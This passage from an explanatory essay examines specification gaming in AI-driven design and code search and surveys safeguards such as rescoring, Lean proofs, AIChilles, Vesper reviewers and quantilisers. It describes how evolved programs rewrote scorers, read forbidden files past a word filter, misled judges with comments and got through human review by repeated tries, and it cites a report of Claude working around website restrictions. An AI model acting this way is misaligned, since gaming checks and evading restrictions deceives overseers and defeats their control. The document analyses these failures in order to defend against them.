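Human review of an AI's plans depends on the information reviewers receive. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of its plan may leave out a serious drawback or present it in the most attractive light. *Tools versus agents* argues that most plans would work better with the AI's continued help. A search for the best plan will therefore favour those that keep people coming back for more advice, even if the program has no desire for influence.

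A reviewer who misses few harmful plans can also let one through if a search keeps trying. Suppose the reviewer catches 99 per cent of harmful plans. If a system submits 100 different harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. If the search used the reviewer's approval as its score, the error rate itself would rise, because the search would favour plans with faults the reviewer misses.

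Competition may also push people out of the process. If a person's decisions take up half the time of a task, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human role shrank in a form of chess that paired people with programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and by about 2007 human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

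The essay also argues that agents will be better than tools even at thinking, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering, so with enough data to learn when that is best, it should do at least as well as a tool. AgentDiscover's lead over systems with fixed search rules is modest evidence for this view.

Drexler expects people to keep control of high-level strategy, because a few hours' delay rarely matters there and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. That seems plausible for a decision about a new power station, but much less so for financial trading, where he agrees that speed favours direct control by AI. He shows that powerful search doesn't require an open-ended agent, and the ST5 antenna and the colouring theorem are real examples of such search. Whether companies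 and governments will be content with bounded services depends on their incentives.

### Counting the bad solutions

Another argument for danger is that, among all the goals an AI could have, far more would lead it to behave well during training for the wrong reasons than for the right ones. On this argument, training that rewards good behaviour will probably produce an AI with a bad goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that it would also predict that neural networks never work on new data. Suppose a network has learned to label every photograph in its training set correctly as a cat or a dog, and is then given 100 new ones. There are 2^100 ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with the training data, and only about one in 65 quadrillion gets at least 90 right. If training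 picked among them at random, a network would almost never do this well, but networks routinely do.

The counting argument is mistaken because it treats every possibility as equally likely, which is also the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Training strongly favours some rules over others. Defenders of the argument reply that we should count settings of the network's internal numbers instead of possible behaviours, because many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. This version correctly allows for networks to generalise. But its defenders still have to show that training favours harmful goals, and they can no longer do that just by counting those goals.

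Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't apply to edge instantiation, because Yudkowsky's claim is about the highest-scoring plan, not a typical one. He makes this distinction himself. The problem with the smiling faces is that counting smiles systematically favours tiny ones, not that "smile" is ambiguous and a random interpretation might be strange. Even if 999,999 in a million plans were harmless, an exhaustive search would return the harmful one if it scored highest.

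Real training, however, searches only part of the space. It makes gradual changes from a starting point and stops well short of the best possible score, so its biases may keep it away from extreme plans. Those biases may also lead it to an exploit early, as happened in AdaEvolve's search with the incomplete schedules. Which of these happens depends on the system, so people have to test it to find out.

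### Whether human text supplies the missing constraints

Many of the constraints missing from design searches were things any engineer knows. Frames must withstand wind, lenses can't be 20 metres thick, and a schedule should include all the work. Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about such matters, including why people fill cauldrons, so a model could check with the user or stop at four buckets. On this view, the old examples apply to programs given only a short formula, and the second premise of the argument is out of date.

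Drexler anticipated part of this in 2019. He proposed using models that predict human approval and disapproval to add standard features by default, drop options with bad side effects and remind people of what they had overlooked. He also noted that machine translation works without a formal definition of a good translation, so a machine can do a task well without an exact specification. Simon had expected much the same of a program with enough knowledge.

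This reply is strong when the model's knowledge is used before or alongside the search, for example to list constraints for engineers to check. It is weaker when the model scores the plans. A prediction of approval is then a proxy like any other, and a search can find plans that the predictor overrates, as Christiano's team found with the wedding stories. Unfamiliar plans are a particular problem because a wide search is meant to find them, yet human text describes them least.

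A model can also know what people want without acting on it. Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, which learn from internet data, have not removed the old failures and can "supercharge" them. The code searches suggest how, since a language model can write working code that alters a scorer or, as in ACES, a convincing comment that misleads a judge. Broad knowledge therefore makes the intended task clearer to a model, but also lets the search reach more exploits.

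A collection of 26 accounts can show that the range of exploits has widened, but not that exploits have become more common per task. Beyond these accounts, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. Claude could presumably explain what such a restriction is for, which suggests that a model's understanding of what people want doesn't reliably control what it does.

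### The limits of the proxy diagnosis

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a score. A score broad enough to capture everything people value is too complicated to write down, while a score simple enough to use leaves out things that matter. Neth adds that agreeing on general rules of rational choice doesn't help, because an AI with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone. Despite the paper's title, he doesn't deny that proxies are a good explanation of what goes wrong.

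Neth argues that proxies are more worrying in AI than elsewhere because developers optimise AI systems heavily and because a system used worldwide can repeat the same mistake everywhere. He cites flattery by chatbots as a current example. Users tend to like flattery, so training on their reactions rewards it.

But Neth's result doesn't show how soon harm begins. It also leaves out events outside the AI's control, which might stop the AI from pushing the neglected attributes to their minimum. And it assumes that an AI maximises a score, which he acknowledges is controversial.

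That last assumption matters because a search has a score even when the thing it produces has no goal. The ST5 antenna came from a search for good signal coverage, but the antenna itself has no goal. The schedule with 3 of 300 transactions involved no intent to cheat. Most of the design cases are like these, and they show that selecting for a score can produce harmful or useless results without any bad motive, which is enough for Bostrom's first danger.

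A trained AI can differ from other designs found by search, because it may make plans itself. Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a network could learn to run its own search, with a goal that differs from the score used to train it. The trained AI might aim at the score, at what its developers wanted, or at something else that happened to correlate with both during training. It might also have no general aim, only a collection of habits. Drexler stresses that reward is a signal used to adjust a system, and that the resulting system need not seek it.

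Amodei's boat-racing agent, which kept circling the same three targets, may have learned to pursue targets or only to steer in a circle at that place. Both would have earned the same points, so the score can't show which it learned. The researchers could have tested this by moving the targets to another part of the lagoon and watching whether the boat followed.

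## Checking results and limiting the search

Moving the targets would test the boat in a situation it was not trained on. Many safeguards for machine-made designs similarly test the winning design after the search has finished, using a test that the search could not influence. Others apply before or during the search, and some deliberately weaken it.

### Scoring the winner again

The easiest check is to run the winning design through a second evaluator, with fresh test cases and preferably with scoring code that someone else wrote. Fresh cases show whether the design won by luck, and separate code helps find faults in the original scorer. A mistake common to both evaluators will go undetected, as the false prices in IBM's audit did until the researchers compared them with the real network.

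Contest results from Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest when a second score matters. AgentDiscover tuned its programs for past contests on public test cases. In one contest, it and its rival CORAL were level to within rounding on those cases, but CORAL did better on the official tests. In another, AgentDiscover's average cost on the public cases was 12 per cent below CORAL's, and it stayed ahead on the official tests.

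The second test stops being independent if people repeatedly use it to choose designs. An engineer who runs it on 1,000 designs and keeps the one that scores best is using it as a proxy, so the optimiser's curse applies again. Engineers can guard against this by reserving some test cases and using them only once, on the final design.

### Building the design

A physical test needs a working copy of the design and a way to measure it. It removes any advantage the design got from errors in a simulator, and nobody has to understand the design first. NASA approved the ST5 antenna through physical testing. But testing can be slow, and one of the quantum states from Krenn's searches took experimenters more than three years.

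A test result covers only the conditions of the test. Layzell's radio passed as an oscillator on real hardware because it was tested near the computers whose signals it was picking up. Varying the conditions helps, but a few passes are weak evidence. A design that fails in a quarter of all conditions has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten tests under randomly chosen conditions. If a fault appears in only 1 per cent of conditions, it takes about 300 such tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

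### Proof checkers

For mathematical results, a proof checker such as Lean can give certainty, so there is no need to test a sample of cases. Given a precise statement and a proof in the checker's own language, a small core program confirms that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Readers don't have to follow the argument or trust its author, which makes the method well suited to proofs by AI. The main drawback is that the argument must be written out in full detail, including steps a mathematician would skip.

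A Lean file can also contain an extra axiom that assumes what the author should have proved, or the placeholder `sorry`, which stands for a missing piece of proof. Lean warns about `sorry` and can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so these gaps are easy to find if someone looks.

Lean doesn't check whether the statement is the one people intended. Its main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because every division must have some result. A search for a number whose reciprocal is 0 could therefore return 0 with a valid proof, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. Contradictory conditions cause a similar problem. Lean would accept a proof that every frame weighing both less than 500 and more than 600 kilograms is safe, since there are no such frames.

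Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it matters even for honest results. For instance, readers of OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT can tell only from the statement that Lean has checked the weaker of the two bounds.

### A search for the program's weak spots

Most programs come without a proof, so someone has to choose cases to test them on. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for those cases. The tool takes an original program, usually written by a person, and a version of it that an AI system has evolved, and looks for inputs on which the evolved version does worse.

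1. It reads the scoring code to find what can vary between test cases, such as the number of processors. A language model works out which combinations are valid, and AIChilles tries some of them on the original program.
2. Four language-model agents search separately for crashes, slow running, high memory use and worse answers. An input counts only if the original program handles it better.
3. The search stores inputs with MAP-Elites, sorted by how often they make each part of the evolved program run. This discourages it from finding the same bug repeatedly.
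4. AIChilles groups the failures by the function that seems responsible, and a language model drafts an explanation of each.

Zhou and colleagues applied it to 30 evolved programs from five tasks and found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 slowdowns, 11 cases of excessive memory use, 7 crashes and 6 worse answers. Many of the slowdowns came from added complexity. One program for Prism, the task of placing language models on servers, had grown from 45 lines to 456 and tried many arrangements, whereas the original made a single pass.

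One of the crashes occurred in a program that decides how many copies to make of each part of a language model, so that no processor gets overloaded. The original version makes one copy at a time, always of the busiest part. The evolved version picks the 20 busiest parts at once. When a model had only eight parts, it crashed trying to read a ninth.

On Prism, the tool took 2.4 hours of processor time and about $9 of model use. Random testing ran for nearly six hours. Neither it nor the other three methods in the comparison found a case of worse answers on any task.

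AIChilles can also run inside the search. Zhou and colleagues added it to AdaEvolve and gave a score of −100 to any candidate in which AIChilles found a weakness.

| Task | Original program | Evolved | Evolved with AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Reordering tables for a language model | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
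| Copying parts of a model | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

On transaction scheduling, a gain of about half shrank to 4 per cent, and on Prism a gain of a fifth disappeared. Only the copying task did better with the check. Even when the language model was warned about the four kinds of weakness, AIChilles found at least one in the winning program for every task.

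AIChilles could find no weaknesses in the final programs, but the search had selected them for passing its tests, so a different tool might still find some. The rule is also strict, because a program that gives much better answers on ordinary inputs and a slightly worse one on a single odd input gets the same −100 as one that crashes. Some of the lost gains may therefore have been real improvements. When an evolved program sometimes crashes or takes too long, an engineer could often keep it and switch to the original in those cases.

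### A second agent that reads the code

AIChilles runs programs to find their faults, whereas Vesper has a language model read them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper as a program search in which one agent writes candidates and a second inspects each one after scoring. If the second agent judges that a candidate exploits the scorer, the system bars that candidate from becoming a parent. This is meant to stop one exploit from spreading through the population, as the incomplete schedules did in AdaEvolve.

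The test problem was packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, scored by the sum of the radii. When a stronger model wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 8 per cent of candidates in one setting and 17 per cent in another. When a cheaper model wrote them, it flagged none. Without the reviewer, the stronger model's highest recorded score was over 10 billion, which is impossible for circles inside that square.

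The best scores reported by Ishibashi and colleagues don't support their claim that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results. Before reporting the results of searches without a reviewer, they removed every score above 3. With those scores removed, the searches with a reviewer tied in one of four comparisons, at 2.63599, and did slightly worse in the other three. Each setting had only two runs, so these small differences mean little. The reviewer also used part of the budget, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates.

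The simple cut-off worked because no real packing can score above 3. The circles' total area is at most 1, the area of the square:

π(r₁² + r₂² + ... + r₂₆²) ≤ 1

For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The cut-off therefore removes only false scores. But it would miss an exploit that scored 2.7, and many tasks have no known upper limit. A reviewer could help in such cases, but Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often theirs flagged honest programs.

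### Checking the scorer before the search

Finding a loophole before a search wastes less work than finding it afterwards. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a critique agent in AlphaEvolve's interface that does this check. The agent is a language model whose prompt lists loopholes the AlphaEvolve team has seen. It reads the user's problem statement, starting program and scoring function, and reports likely faults. The user can also do a short trial run and look at a picture of the result.

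Eleven mathematicians used the interface for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. They found the critique helpful, but exploits remained common. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". One evolved program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve can't edit the scoring function, but the objects passed to that function could still make it return a wrong score.

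The mathematicians usually began with short runs, looked at the resulting constructions, closed any loopholes and started again. They had no strict limits on computing, so restarting was less of a burden for them than it would be for most people. The study did not compare users with and without the critique agent, and it describes the evidence for its tools as limited.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues repaired several published scorers while preparing tests for AgentDiscover. The faults fell into a few recurring patterns.

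| Task | What the scorer allowed | False score | Comparison | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a table | returning one row over and over | 0.994 | 0.737, best honest result | check that all the original rows are there |
| Cleaning a noisy signal | returning only two data points | 0.926 | 0.727, the true signal | check the length |
| Cleaning a noisy signal | replacing a function used in scoring | 200 million | 0.727, the true signal | calculate the score in a separate process |
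| Copying parts of a model | printing hidden data for later candidates to use | 0.201 | 0.153, best honest result | withhold printed output |

In the copying task, candidates also read a file containing the future workloads they were supposed to predict. A filter for forbidden words did not stop them, because a program can assemble a file's name from pieces, so the researchers had to remove the file from the place where candidates run.

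These repairs take programming time, and hiding printed output and error messages makes genuine mistakes harder to fix. But the repairs don't penalise unusual programs, since no legitimate solution needs to rewrite its scorer.

They also can't correct a bad measure. Even after the length check, the score for cleaning signals rewards smoothness so much that an over-smoothed answer can score higher than the true signal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues left this fault in so that their results would remain comparable with earlier ones. Scoring a known correct answer is an easy way to find this kind of fault, because no other answer should score higher.

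### An engineer who steps in halfway

People can also supply a missing requirement during the search. Ha, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried this with topology optimisation, which normally runs without anyone intervening. Their MIT study, *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures*, has since appeared in *Communications Engineering*.

1. The program distributes material for stiffness as usual, but pauses after 50 rounds.
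2. A neural network marks the part of the design that an engineer would probably want to change.
3. The engineer accepts, adjusts or rejects the marked region and sets a new minimum thickness inside it.
4. The program optimises the whole structure again with that limit.

The main example is an L-shaped bracket. Its longest strut was under compression, which can make a long, thin strut **buckle**, or suddenly bow sideways. The score measured only stiffness, so it did not account for buckling. The network marked the strut, and the user spent 15 seconds adjusting the region and tripled the minimum thickness. Abaqus, a separate structural program, calculated that the bracket's buckling load had risen by 39 per cent, from 0.00662 to 0.00920 times the load in the model. The process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for an ordinary run.

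The comparison takes its lower buckling load from the design at the 50-round pause, not from a finished design from an ordinary run, so some of the gain may have come from completing the search. The extra 15 seconds also do not include the 3.8 hours needed to train the network.

In another example, the user set a larger minimum thickness around a joint where six struts met. The new design had five struts there, and the smallest angle between them doubled to 41 degrees, which makes the joint easier to build.

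Nobody has yet shown that the network can predict what engineers want, and Ha and colleagues leave studies with real users for later. It trained on about 110,000 designs in which a program had marked either the longest strut or the joint with the most struts, so it learned two simple rules, and it followed them imperfectly. For the longest strut, the area it marked and the correct area overlapped by 58 per cent on average, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either.

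Optimising again after the change is still a good idea. An engineer who thickens a strut by hand after optimisation may spoil the rest of the design, whereas the program can move material elsewhere or replace three thin struts with two thick ones. The danger is that engineers will remove whatever looks odd. In *New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026), Ha says that engineers are "always very skeptical" of computer programs, especially when the designs are unexpected. So far the system lets engineers only thicken or thin a region, which limits how much they can improve or damage a design.

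### Quantilisers

None of these checks limits how strongly the search selects for score. If all of them miss an exploit, a longer search is more likely to find it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the **quantiliser**, which limits this selection directly.

A quantiliser takes a score, a fraction q and a **base distribution**, a source of random candidates that people already trust, such as the designs experienced engineers would submit. It ranks the candidates by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, a program could draw 10,000 designs, keep the 100 with the highest scores and return any one of them. More computing doesn't make the selection stronger, because with a million draws the program would still pick at random from the best 1%, or 10,000 designs. With q = 0.01, the result represents about 8 bits of search pressure on average.

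Taylor's guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let B(x) be the probability of drawing design x from the base distribution, and Q(x) the probability that the quantiliser returns it. Designs outside the best fraction have Q(x) = 0. Those inside keep their relative probabilities, but the probabilities must now add up to 1 instead of q, so the quantiliser divides each of them by q. For every design, then,

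Q(x) ≤ B(x)/q

Now let c(x) be the harm that design x would do, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all designs gives

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(x)c(x)

The left side is the expected cost of using the quantiliser, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of using a random base design. The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most that of a random base design divided by q, even if nobody knows which designs are harmful or why.

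Suppose one base design in a million is harmful and q = 0.01. Among 100 million base designs, about 100 are harmful, and the best-scoring 1 per cent contains a million designs. Even if all 100 harmful designs are in that group, the quantiliser has a 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, chance of picking one.

A quantiliser would also do well in the earlier best-of-n example, where one candidate in 1,000 had an enormous error. Those overrated candidates make up a tenth of the best-scoring 1 per cent, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 avoids them nine times in ten. The expected true value of the candidate it picks is about 1.7, slightly above the peak for best-of-n, and drawing more candidates doesn't reduce it.

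The limit applies to each design separately, so it is stricter than a penalty on KL divergence, which restricts only an average. With q = 0.01, a design that the base distribution produces once in a trillion draws can appear at most once in 10 billion.

### What the guarantee requires

The bound is useful only if the base distribution is very safe. If one base design in 100 is harmful, q = 0.01 gives no protection, because every design in the best-scoring group could be harmful. Very small risks are also hard to measure, since confirming a risk of one in a million by sampling would take millions of designs, and someone would have to recognise the harmful ones. A language model that imitates engineers could supply the designs. But if it proposes a harmful design once in 10,000 draws instead of once in a million, the bound at q = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

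The bound also covers only a single choice. If a system makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful choice is 63 per cent. If a program quantilises each step of a plan separately, the probability of a particular harmful plan can grow by a factor of up to 1/q at each step. With three steps and q = 0.01, that plan could become a million times as likely as it was without quantilising. The program should therefore draw and rank whole plans.

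Another objection is that a quantiliser will probably miss the rarest good designs, because the inequality that limits the chance of choosing a harmful design applies equally to brilliant ones. If the base distribution for the tank frame were all 2^40 frames with equal probability, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would have at most a 1 in 11 billion chance of returning the lightest safe frame on each attempt. A smaller q would improve the odds but weaken the guarantee by the same factor.

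Limiting the search in this way is a poor choice when the score is exact and a wrong answer does no harm, as in the search for cap sets. It makes more sense when a fairly good design is enough and a failure would do serious harm. People can also add to the base distribution as they learn. For instance, once physicists understood Melvin's trick with overlapping paths, they could have included it among the arrangements they trusted.

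### Which safeguards keep strange designs

The safeguards differ in their grounds for rejecting a design, and this largely determines what happens to a strange one that is actually good.

| Safeguard | Grounds for rejection | A strange but good design |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | a step does not follow | survives if someone can write out the proof |
| Physical test | it fails a measurement | survives if someone pays to build it |
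| Repaired scorer | the output is invalid | survives |
| AIChilles in the loop | it does worse than the original on some input | disappears if it has one weak spot |
| Vesper's second agent | the code looks like an exploit | survives if the agent judges it correctly |
| Engineer's guidance | a part looks wrong | may lose the part that made it good |
| Conservative predictor | it is unlike past designs | gets a lower score |
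| Quantiliser | it is rare in the base distribution | almost never appears |

Wrong rejections do less damage if the system keeps the rejected designs. Vesper's rule, for example, only has to stop a suspect program from becoming a parent. A person could examine the program later and put it back.

A limit on believable scores can catch errors, but it can also discard real results if it is assumed rather than derived. The limit of 2.88 for 26 circles follows from their areas, so it can't exclude a real packing. But if Krenn had built his assumed limit of nine dimensions into Melvin as an error filter, the filter would have discarded the ten-dimensional state.
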